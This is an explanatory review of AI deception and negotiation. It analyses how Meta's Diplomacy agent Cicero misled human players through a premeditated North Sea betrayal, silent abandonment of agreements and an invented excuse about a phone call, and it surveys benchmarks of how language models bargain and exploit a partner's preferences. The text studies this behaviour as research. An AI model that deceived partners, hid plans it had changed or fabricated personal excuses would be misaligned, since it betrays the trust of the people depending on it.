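A player can punish a betrayal only after it has happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to warn players beforehand by using Cicero's value function to check whether an offer is too good to be true.

Suppose England proposes that France send its fleet south from Brest, and promises in return to stay out of the Channel. The detector compares what would happen if each side did or didn't follow the proposal. The values in the following example are invented percentages of the final score.

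| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | France's value if it accepts, minus its value if it keeps to its own plan, when England keeps its word | 20 − 17 = 3 |
| Switch | France's value if it accepts and England keeps its word, minus its value if it accepts and England attacks | 20 − 11 = 9 |
| Edge | England's value from attacking if France accepts, minus its value from attacking if France keeps to its own plan | 19 − 15 = 4 |

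All three numbers are positive, so the offer is attractive to France, France would lose a lot if England broke its word, and England would benefit from France's trust. A small neural network is used to flag lies based on these numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording.

The detector was tested on 1,000 messages from human games, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, a precision of 95%. But it missed the other 61 lies, so its recall was only 24%. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model given the board, the message and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders, flagged almost half of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. It was a small model even for its time, so a current model might do much better.

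The detector's precision fell to 73% on a larger set of games. Reviewers of those games judged its warnings by comparing what senders had promised with what they then did, so this figure measures how well the detector predicts broken commitments, which aren't always lies.

A player can therefore catch some lies by working out what the proposer would gain from betrayal, without modeling what the proposer believes. The values may not explain all of the detector's success, since it also uses the wording. They also show only whether the proposer would gain from betrayal, not whether it will betray. In the detector's one false alarm, Germany made Russia an offer it could have profited from breaking, then kept its word.

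A belief model might help more with the kinds of lies that the detector missed. Of those 61 lies, 41 contained no proposed moves for the detector to evaluate. When the researchers hand-corrected the program's reading of the other 20, recall rose only to 30%. Players also lie by feigning loyalty, inventing excuses and hiding information, none of which has to involve a proposed move.

Suppose Germany falsely tells France that England has found out about the planned attack from Brest. Germany proposes nothing, so there is no bait to measure. France could still doubt the message if it kept track of who knew about the plan and saw that nobody could have told England.

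## How Cicero misled its partners despite a design for honesty

The agents that feigned interest in books or broke their contracts had no instructions to be honest. Meta's team tried to make Cicero honest, but critics soon disputed whether the team had succeeded.

### What Meta claimed

In the main paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter that the team had designed Cicero "to never intentionally backstab". Meta AI's website advertises Cicero's strength "through its use of honesty".

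Lewis added in the same tweet that Cicero sometimes changes its mind, so the claim is narrower than it sounds. Noam Brown was more explicit in the question-and-answer session the team held as MetaAI_Official in December 2022. Brown wrote that Cicero could still attack any player and "might strategically withhold details of its plans from that player".

Alexander Miller, another team member, wrote in MetaAI_Official's replies that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who was also on the team, added there that Cicero "lied" only by accident, saying it meant each message when it sent it and changed its plan later.

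Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games for their survey and came to the opposite conclusion. They call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse Meta of persuading the journal *Science* to publish a falsehood about Cicero's honesty. Courthouse News quotes Peter Park, the survey's first author, as saying they found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". The survey gives no total, but it describes four incidents in enough detail to compare with Cicero's design.

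### What the honesty rule leaves out

Cicero's main safeguard is the intent, the plan that its planner passes to the language model. The intent is always Cicero's actual current plan, so the language model never receives a false plan to describe. But the intent covers very little of what a partner would want to know.

When Cicero writes to England, the intent contains Cicero's moves and England's but not Germany's, even if Cicero and Germany have just agreed on an attack. Cicero can therefore describe its own orders accurately without mentioning the German fleet about to arrive.

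The planner supplies only the current turn's moves in Cicero's intent. The moves for later turns, up to the next turn on which units can move, come from a network that imitates the plans people discuss in their messages. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, and because the position will have changed so much by then that finding the best move matters less. If Cicero promises England support next spring, the promise reflects what a person might say, and the planner hasn't checked whether Cicero would benefit from keeping it. The intent filter doesn't check this either, because it examines only Cicero's own move on the current turn.

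Cicero can also pair an honest account of its own orders with a self-serving suggestion, since the planner picks the recipient's half of the intent to benefit Cicero. Suppose Cicero, as France, plans to enter the Channel, and England could plausibly send a fleet to Norway or keep it at home. The attack goes better if the fleet leaves, so Cicero will tend to write a message recommending the move to Norway, and everything in that message could be true.

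The team also meant Cicero to keep quiet about its planned attacks. Bakhtin and colleagues compare full candor in Diplomacy to announcing that you are about to play rock in rock-paper-scissors, and they built the value filter partly to remove messages that would warn a victim. The rules for starting conversations probably have a similar effect. Cicero tries to write to every player during the first two years of a game. After that, it still tries to contact any player with whom it plans to exchange support or attack a common enemy, but a network that imitates human habits determines whether it writes to the players it plans to attack.

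If Cicero does write to someone it is about to attack, its language model has few honest messages to imitate, because players in the human games it learned from rarely told their victims the truth about an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes took the model outside its training data. They don't describe what it wrote in those cases, but it may well have written the kind of friendly messages that neighbors usually exchange.

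### The promise to protect the North Sea

The most serious of the four incidents took place in game 438141, where Cicero played France. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that "England thinks I'm supporting him". Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

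Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero allied itself with England only after it had planned with Germany to betray England. The order of events does rule out the simplest version of Goff's account, in which Cicero makes a sincere promise and then gets a better offer, since here the better offer came before the promise.

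A forum user who wrote about the incident pointed out a more complicated possibility. Cicero updates its plan after every message, so it could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, dropped the plan while writing to England, and taken it up again afterwards. The remark about what England thinks would then describe an impression that England had formed from an abandoned plan. The user considered this technically possible but an absurd defense, because the messages and moves misled England whatever was happening inside Cicero.

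Cicero's plans change as it talks. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn with those it gave after the conversations. The number of times it supported other players' units rose from 5.8 to 6.9 per game. This comparison doesn't measure how often a plan reverses twice within five minutes.

The way the team ran Cicero suggests another possible explanation, which fits neither side's description. To keep up with five-minute turns, the team used a separate machine for the conversation with each player, plus one that updated Cicero's orders. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to write, and new messages from Germany did not interrupt the machine that was writing to England. England could therefore receive a promise based on a plan that the conversation with Germany had already overturned. In that case, Cicero had no single plan for the promise to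 match or contradict. But because the delay is so short, this explanation works only if Cicero was writing to both players at almost the same time.

A failure of the intent filter seems at least as likely. Cicero may have planned to attack throughout while the language model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan. The filter missed about a third of the contradictions in a small test, and this one would have been hard to catch because Cicero promised to help *if* someone invaded, which doesn't clearly conflict with an order to move a French fleet somewhere else. In the MetaAI_Official session, Jonathan Gray said only that the filter removed "the most egregious cases". If the value filter was active, it would probably have favored the promise, since a reassured England is less likely to defend.

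To choose between these explanations, we would need to know the intent behind each message. Goff's account has some weight because the team could look at Cicero's plans as it played, while Park and colleagues rely on the messages. But Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. If the promise to England was one of these, Cicero wasn't planning to keep it even when it sent the message.

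Cicero could have misled England in a way that served its attack without having planned to. Park and colleagues write that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance, which implies that it chose the attack first and the promise as a step toward it. But Cicero's planner searches over the orders for one turn, and a promise to a third player isn't an order. The value filter can rank a misleading message above a candid one, but only after the language model has drafted both.

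Cicero's remark to Germany attributes a false belief to England, apparently correctly. The language model had Cicero's conversation with England in its input, so it may have inferred what England believed. It may instead have imitated the human players it learned from, who presumably write such things to their accomplices. A counterfactual probe could distinguish these explanations by making England's replies express suspicion and leaving everything else the same. If the model was tracking England's belief, it should then stop telling Germany that England expects support.

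### The abandoned demilitarized zone

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players keep free of units. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. This time the promise came first, so "it changed its mind" is a fair description, but it doesn't explain why the promise did so little to constrain Cicero.

Cicero misled its partners largely because the rule for choosing its orders gives a weight of only 0.003 to the bonus for moves that fit the conversation. Even a promise that people almost never break therefore has little effect on its orders. The following figures assume that Cicero can only keep the promise or attack.

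| How often people keep such a promise | Gain in expected score that outweighs it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.66 percentage points |
| 99% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 99.9% | 2.1 percentage points |

Capturing a single supply center can gain Cicero more than three times what it takes to outweigh a promise that people keep 999 times in 1,000. Suppose a game is about to end with Cicero on eight centers and the others on seven, six, five, four, three and one. Under the league's scoring by squares, Cicero would get 64/200, or 32%. If it takes one center from the player with six, it gets 81/206, or about 39%, a gain of seven points. A center captured early is worth less because so much can still happen, but even a small gain can be enough to change the decision.

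Promises also have some further influence on Cicero. It evaluates only about 35 possible sets of orders, the ones a person would be most likely to give after the same conversation, so it may not consider a betrayal that people would hardly ever commit. The team also multiplied its weights on human-like play by ten for the first turn of a game, apparently including the 0.003 weight, which would make opening promises harder to break.

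Older promises can lose all influence. Emily Dinan explained in the MetaAI_Official session that Cicero's models usually see only the last few turns of dialogue. Once an agreement from 1902 drops out of that window, the bonus no longer reflects it unless the players mention it again. The demilitarized zone didn't last long enough for this to matter, but it would matter in a long alliance.

A change of mind also doesn't explain why Cicero would leave England uninformed, since people who sincerely change their plans can tell those relying on them. Warning England would give up the advantage of surprise, and Cicero's value filter tends to remove such messages. So even if the promise was honest when Cicero made it, the design helps keep England believing it after it has become false. This is deception under Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition, but many philosophers would call it withholding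 information.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of an agent learning to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. This isn't quite right, because Meta's team built the hiding into a filter that predicts what the opponent will do. But the filter doesn't estimate what the opponent believes, so the example still supports the paper's broader point that an agent can conceal a plan without targeting the other player's reasoning.

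### The attack on Russia

In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked the person playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues took this exchange from a tweet by Haydn Belfield.

A non-aggression agreement is a promise not to attack for as long as the agreement lasts. An intent cannot represent this promise because it lists only specific orders, and only through the next movement turn. The planner therefore reevaluates the attack each turn, with only the small bonus favoring peace.

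Cicero's explanation might even be true, because its planner assigns a higher probability to a Russian attack when Russia has more to gain from one, even if Russia fully intends to keep the agreement. The higher that estimated probability, the better the planner can rate a first strike by Austria.

However, the language model had no access to the planner's reasons, and intents can't control its explanations. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one of the nonsense classifiers on bad justifications because the model wrote so many. Cicero's answer to Russia is the kind of thing people say after a betrayal, and Cicero could have produced it whatever the planner had computed.

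Park and colleagues write that Cicero was explaining "its deception", but the exchange took place after the attack and doesn't show what Cicero was planning when it made the agreement. Without Cicero's earlier intents, we know only that it broke a commitment. The evidence of premeditation is much weaker here than in the North Sea incident, where Cicero discussed the attack before making the promise.

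### The phone call

In the last incident, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan posted the exchange on Twitter with a "lol".

None of the safeguards based on plans could have stopped this, because a remark about a phone call has nothing to do with orders. Meta's researchers knew that the language model invented details about its personal life, the website and earlier games, because the people it had learned from often chatted about such things. They compiled a list of about 100 words and phrases to block, including "timezone" and "internet". The list caught ten of 1,330 sampled draft messages, but evidently had no entry that matched the remark about the phone call.

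Meta also advertised Cicero's small talk, saying on the Meta AI website that Cicero might "even just engage in casual chit-chat" on almost any subject a human player might bring up. Cicero has no life outside the game, so anything it says about its own life is bound to be made up.

Park and colleagues call the excuse a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust in Cicero as a person with a girlfriend. In an appendix, they also attribute the message to a goal of winning the game by building trust. The message may well have increased trust, but little in Cicero's design suggests that Cicero had this goal. Its value function does not account for trust, and the team describes no component that estimates whether a player suspects a bot. The language model had presumably learned that people who have been away offer excuses like this one.

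Cicero's excuse about a phone call was false, but we have no evidence that Cicero believed it was false, which a lie requires. The excuse also doesn't clearly meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which requires a regular pattern; a habit of inventing such excuses would meet it more easily. Williams (2024), in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us*, describes apparent deception as AI "mindlessly achieving the goals we've set for it". That description fits the broken promise to England better than the phone call excuse, which may not have served any goal that Cicero's planner computed.

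People were also responsible for the false belief that the excuse supported, which was that Cicero was human. Meta's researchers kept its identity secret to see whether it could pass as human, and because they expected players to treat a known bot differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. The researchers told all the players about Cicero afterwards and asked for their consent before publishing the conversations. They also considered having a person write Cicero's chat after games, but Goff said in the MetaAI_Official session that this would have felt like "faking it".

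### How well "expert liar" describes Cicero

Four incidents are too few to show how often Cicero misled people. The rough counts of broken commitments in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggest it did so less often than its opponents did. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

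But Cicero could keep nearly all of its stated commitments and still mislead a partner when it mattered most. Counts of broken commitments miss much of what Park and colleagues object to, such as a plan that Cicero didn't reveal or a phone call it invented. A promise to help if someone invades is also hard to score.

The team's safeguards don't settle the dispute because they check each message separately, against the plan at that moment. As another forum commenter argued, honesty is a property of a whole system, and a system made of honest parts can still behave deceptively. In Cicero's case, the language model describes the current plan, the planner can later change it, and the value filter blocks messages that would reveal the change. England can then receive only sincere messages and still be unprepared for the attack.

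Goff has said that Cicero got better results when it was honest and worked with its allies for a long time. Even if this behavior tended to win, that doesn't mean Cicero gave honesty any weight of its own beyond the small bonus for human-like moves.

Meta seems to have said little about the transcripts since. When Park and colleagues published their survey in *Patterns* in 2024, the company told the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy, according to a report reposted by Prophecy Update (2024). That statement addresses the worry that Cicero might deceive people outside the game, but not whether it lied to England.

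Park and colleagues had already argued that restricting such systems to one game isn't enough, because research on them can help others build deceptive products. They suggest that an ethics board might have asked Meta to study cooperation in a cooperative game instead. That would have removed much of the incentive to mislead, but also the situation Meta wanted to study, in which an agent has to win the trust of people who have good reason to withhold it.

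## Inferring the other side's preferences and making use of them

Cicero's designers wrote a rule that turned its forecasts of other players into orders. A language model that bargains by itself has no such rule, so it may correctly infer its partner's preferences in its reasoning and then make an offer that doesn't reflect them. Bargaining experiments can detect this failure because researchers can check the model's inference and its offer separately.

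### What bargaining benchmarks measure

Early benchmarks mostly recorded whether two language models reached a deal and on what terms. One of the best known is NegotiationArena, which Federico Bianchi and colleagues released in 2024. Cosentino and colleagues describe it as covering resource exchanges, price haggling, and ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Bianchi and colleagues found that tactics such as aggression can change what each side earns.

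A buyer may get a good price by judging the seller well or because the seller gives in to everyone, and we can't tell which from the price alone. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove this uncertainty by replacing one of the two negotiating models with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the remaining model negotiates a single price with the program, which has a hidden reservation price, a hidden degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed formulas determine when the program accepts, walks away or makes a counteroffer, and GPT-5.2 only puts these decisions into words.

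Each of 13 language models played the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of these, no price suited both sides. When a deal was possible, the main score was the share of the available gain that the model got. For example, if a seller would accept as little as 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100, a buyer who settles at 70 gets 30 of the 40 points, a score of 0.75. In every round, the model also estimated its partner's reservation price, urgency and stance, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true values.

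| Negotiator | Deals reached when possible | Share of available gain | Error in estimates of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.639 | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.251 |
| Rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | none made |

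Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time when one was possible, so the deal rate no longer separates good negotiators from mediocre ones. Doubao reached slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but gained much less from them. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did worse than the simple rule.

Models that estimated their partner's preferences more accurately did not reliably earn more. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but ranked ninth of the 13 models in earnings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made the least accurate and ranked fifth. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were more accurate than Gemini's, yet it earned less than a third as much. However, all 13 models' errors were similar in size, and the frontier models' errors did not shrink over ten rounds of negotiation. The estimates may have been little more than default guesses, which would explain why their accuracy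 was so weakly related to earnings.

More informative messages didn't help the models either. The program's wording reflects its true stance in some versions and hides it in others. Every model earned less against the versions that revealed their stance, by between 0.009 and 0.063. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. The wording never affects the program's prices, so a model could presumably have avoided this loss by ignoring it.

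The ranking of the models changed little when the researchers used price histories of real Amazon products. To estimate what the differences would cost a business, they simulated 192 purchases for resale. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best fixed rule earned $48,776.

AgoraBench uses a broader measure of success. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, pair a model that buys with a model that sells in nine kinds of market. Some have a monopoly seller, a seller with a bad reputation or payment by installments, and in most of them either side may misstate the facts. The buyer's score, called MERIT, has three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

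- the buyer's share of the gain, as in TERMS-Bench
- how far the price fell from the seller's opening price toward the seller's cost
- how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted

Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller opens at $550, the buyer would pay up to $500, and they settle on $450. The buyer scores 50/100, or 0.5, on the first part and 100/150, or 0.67, on the second. If the camera is exactly the one the buyer wanted, the weighted total is about 2.2 out of 3. The researchers chose the weights by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. MERIT predicts those choices better than profit alone does, scoring 0.80 against 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5.

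### Adding an explicit estimate of the partner

The buyer can't see the seller's cost, so it must guess it to calculate its own MERIT score. Oh and colleagues made use of this by basing a prompt on the score. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned about tactics such as feigning disinterest. With the new one, the model inferred from the size of the seller's last concession that the cost was probably about $400, then calculated what a price of $450 would be worth.

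This prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.85 to 2.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.46 to 1.78 when each was buying a single product from a DeepSeek model. The estimate of the seller's cost may have helped, but the prompt also told the buyer how the researchers would score it. A better test would keep the scoring rule in the prompt and change only the estimate, to see whether a wrong estimate leads to worse offers.

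Konishi and colleagues separated estimation from the rest of the prompt more cleanly. In their negotiation over a sports facility, they compared using Bayes' rule to estimate the other parties' preferences with having GPT-4.1 guess the other parties' point sheets.

| How all six parties estimated preferences | Mean squared error of the leading party's estimates | Runs in which all six agreed |
|---|---|---|
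| No explicit estimates | none made | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 guessed the points | 163 | 32% |
| Bayes' rule, using offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Bayes' rule, using offers and messages | 159 | 62% |

GPT-4.1's guesses were almost as accurate as the full method's estimates, and more accurate than those based on offers alone. Yet agents using these guesses reached unanimous agreement about half as often as agents using the full method, and less often than agents that made no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the full method did better because its accuracy was more even across the parties. That explains little, since the two methods' largest errors for any one party were similar (217 and 238). Another possibility is that Bayes' rule changes estimates gradually as evidence comes in, while the estimates of a model that guesses anew each time may change abruptly, leading it to propose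 inconsistent deals.

With every method, someone proposed a workable deal in at least 93% of the runs, but the parties often failed to agree on it by the final round.

### A car sale in which one side knows the other's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues tested directly whether a language model can benefit from knowing what its partner wants. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. For every negotiation, the researchers drew new private weights for how much each party valued each term. They rescaled the results so that 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

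In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The prompt advised them to use the other agent's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. Each arrangement had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Negotiations without a deal |
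|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. A seller who used the list well would instead have looked for the best deal for itself among those the buyer would accept. Telling only the buyer made almost no difference to either side.

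The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. In a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. It is safer to conclude that knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the seller than that it hurt the seller.

The result for Qwen3 depends on how failed negotiations are counted. The averages in the table probably cover only completed deals, as those in the study's second experiment do. If a failure counts as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when the seller is informed, while the buyer's barely changes (from 0.57 to 0.56), so the information helps neither side. R1 did not fail more often when the seller was informed, so its buyers gained whether or not failures are counted.

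Buyers did better than sellers in every arrangement, mostly because of the non-price terms. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers could have charged for giving way, but when they gave up their preferred car model or interior, the price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

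The sellers had noticed the list. The researchers used another language model to extract every claim about the partner's wishes from the agents' reasoning. A claim counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important features and the direction the partner preferred. Informed buyers' accuracy passed about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers' accuracy improved more slowly. In one negotiation, an informed buyer noted before making any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

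This accuracy is weak evidence of inference, because the informed agents had the answers in their prompts. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence, though some of their success could come from general knowledge of car sales, since every buyer in the experiment wanted a lower price. The accuracy does show that the agents had the information available when they decided what to offer.

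### Concessions that the partner didn't pay for

Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's offer with its previous one to find out what went wrong between the reasoning and the deal. They put every term on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated two numbers for each change.

The *concession* is the total distance the new offer moves toward what the agent believes its partner wants, counting only features the agent mentions in its reasoning. Moves away from the partner's wishes count as zero. The *own gain* is the average movement on the agent's most important features, positive if the offer moves in the direction the agent prefers and negative if it moves the other way.

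Suppose a seller notes in its reasoning that the buyer wants fast delivery and a low price. The seller's priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value.

| Change in the seller's offer | Concession | Own gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery 0.3 faster, price 0.2 higher | 0.3 | (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1 |
| Delivery 0.3 faster, nothing else | 0.3 | 0 |
| Delivery 0.3 faster, price 0.2 lower | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | (−0.2 + 0) / 2 = −0.1 |

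All three sellers respond to what the buyer wants, but only the first gets something in return. The agents in the experiment mostly behaved like the other two, and their own gain from making a concession was typically near zero or negative. This gain was lowest for the informed side when only one side had the list. Informed sellers apparently used the list to find out what to give the buyer.

These measures can miss a sensible strategy. A seller might concede on delivery now and expect the buyer to raise its price in the next message, but that increase wouldn't appear in the seller's own gain. However, if buyers had raised their prices in return for concessions, sellers who gave up their preferred car model should have ended up with higher prices, and they didn't.

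In 123 negotiations over sedans, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was correlated much more strongly with the first price mentioned than with how much either side cared about price. Oh and colleagues changed the opening price directly and found a similar effect. When the seller of a camera opened at $550 instead of $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average instead of $432. When Gemini made the first offer, it paid $423. Negotiation researchers call this anchoring, and it is common among people too. In the car negotiations, an arbitrary opening price could outweigh accurate information about the partner.

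The researchers then tried to force the agents to trade concessions. Before each message, both agents had to name a feature to concede and a feature to demand in return, and state the package as "I'll give them this if they give me that". When both sides knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%. Completed deals were no closer to Pareto-efficient, and the seller's utility rose only slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463.

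In one exchange, the buyer offered to change the down payment to 15% in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in value back at $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but both agents wanted a better trade-in value in return for their concession, so neither got anything for it. A useful plan would also have covered what to do if the partner refused. Since both agents always used the template together, the experiment can't show whether using it gives an agent an advantage over a partner without it.

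Without the trade plan, giving both sides the information moved completed deals closer to Pareto efficiency, cutting the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053. The information helped the agents avoid some waste, but it didn't help them claim more for themselves.

### Stating a fact about a partner and acting on it

The distinction that Riemer and colleagues draw between literal and functional theory of mind fits this result. An informed seller shows literal theory of mind when it states what the buyer wants. To show functional theory of mind, it has to adapt its offers to that particular buyer. Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions differ from the partner's actual behavior. Their measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the reward an agent loses by not making the best response:

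regret = total reward of the best response − total reward the agent earned

Prediction and regret are measured separately, so a researcher can supply a perfect prediction and see whether regret falls to zero. Riemer and colleagues tested Llama-3 70B this way in rock-paper-scissors, telling it its opponent's next move and the value of every outcome. It still fell short of the best response by 0.24 points per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximizing reward. A simple program that learned by trial and error, without seeing the payoffs, fell short by only 0.08.

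Llama's failure is more basic than the car seller's. A player who knows the opponent will play rock only has to remember that paper beats rock. A seller who knows the buyer's priorities still has to plan a series of offers, guess which will succeed and decide when to stop. The seller may have understood what the buyer's priorities implied but planned badly, whereas Llama apparently failed to apply a fact it had just read.

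A model can also respond to an opponent's pattern of play better than it can describe it. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Against an opponent that always played the same move, it lost only 0.07 points per round, slightly less than the simple program. Yet when asked to predict that opponent's next move, it was right only 64% of the time, so a test made up of questions would have underestimated it. Its skill did not extend to an opponent that played tit-for-tat, against which it lost 0.91 points per round, almost as much as random play would.

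The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between literal and functional theory of mind as a case of the "knowing-doing gap", a mismatch between what language models can state and what they do. If the two abilities are this loosely connected, a benchmark of a model's answers about its partner can't replace a benchmark of the deals it makes, or vice versa.

An agent can also reach a good deal without understanding its partner. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) compares language models with a simple rule for negotiating supply contracts. The rule sets a target and makes counteroffers by randomly adjusting the partner's last offer until it meets the target. It doesn't estimate the partner's preferences, though it benefits from staying close to terms the partner has already proposed. It outperformed the language models, whose contracts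 left at least one side worse off about 15% of the time.

### Whether the gap remains in newer models

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were already old by late 2026, and other evidence suggests that stronger models track opponents well. Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Caroline Wang and three colleagues, who found that frontier language models form highly sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors and similar games. This is a large improvement over the Llama models that Riemer and colleagues tested. But rock-paper-scissors players make only one simple decision each round, so success there doesn't guarantee success in a negotiation over ten terms.

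Training may also have made the models in the car sale too agreeable. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that such training may lead a model to concede too early even if it reasons well. If they are right, the informed sellers may have known how to exploit the list but tried to please the buyer instead.

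The results for Qwen3 only partly fit this explanation. Its sellers gave way, but its buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted, even though the same training produced both. R1 gave way in both roles. Qwen3 might have learned from its training text that sellers try to please customers, which would explain the difference between its buyers and sellers better than general agreeableness does.

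The instructions probably contributed too. Besides the advice about leverage, the prompt for both agents included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a later instruction to converge. A seller that conceded may have been following these instructions. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to repeat the car sale with different instructions, and with versions of a model from before and after the training on human ratings.

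TERMS-Bench provides some evidence on models from early 2026. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's usual earnings and those of a near-optimal policy they calculated for the benchmark. They then checked how much of the gap the model closed when given extra information about its partner. In one version, the model received the exact probability of each possible partner type, updated by Bayes' rule after every round. In the other, it received the partner's actual reservation price, urgency and stance.

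| Model | Gap closed with exact probabilities | Gap closed with the partner's actual type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 131% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 could exceed 100% because the calculated policy is an approximation. The stronger models gained a lot from knowing the partner's type but little from a list of probabilities, even though the list was the best estimate the evidence allowed. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either. In other experiments from the same study, frontier models closed only a limited part of the gap even when they could see the hidden information, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the details of the test.

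A reservation price is also easier to use than a list of priorities. If a buyer learns that the seller will accept $60, the buyer can aim for that price, but a seller who learns that the buyer cares most about delivery and warranty still has to work out what those are worth and what to ask for in return.

### Tests with late-2026 models

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one of its games, two copies of a model trade two resources. The agents always see who owns what. They may also know which resource the other prefers, or exactly what each unit is worth to the other.

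An agent that knows the other side's exact values can find opportunities it would miss if it knew only how the other side ranks the items. Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one unit of X and three of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 3 × 55 − 3 × 45 = 30 | 3 × 95 − 3 × 5 = 270 | 300 |
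| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 3 × 55 − 1 × 45 = 120 | 1 × 95 − 3 × 5 = 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, an equal exchange is a natural offer. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still benefit from giving up all three units of Y for one unit of X. A can demand that trade, which gives A four times as much gain as the equal exchange but reduces the players' combined gain by a third.

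Several models made demands of this kind. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain while reducing both the partner's gain and the total. In markets that gave agent B more room for such demands, learning the exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 of these counteroffers per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern. Unlike the sellers in the car sale, these models acted on what they knew about their partner's preferences, and the agent in the better position profited from it.

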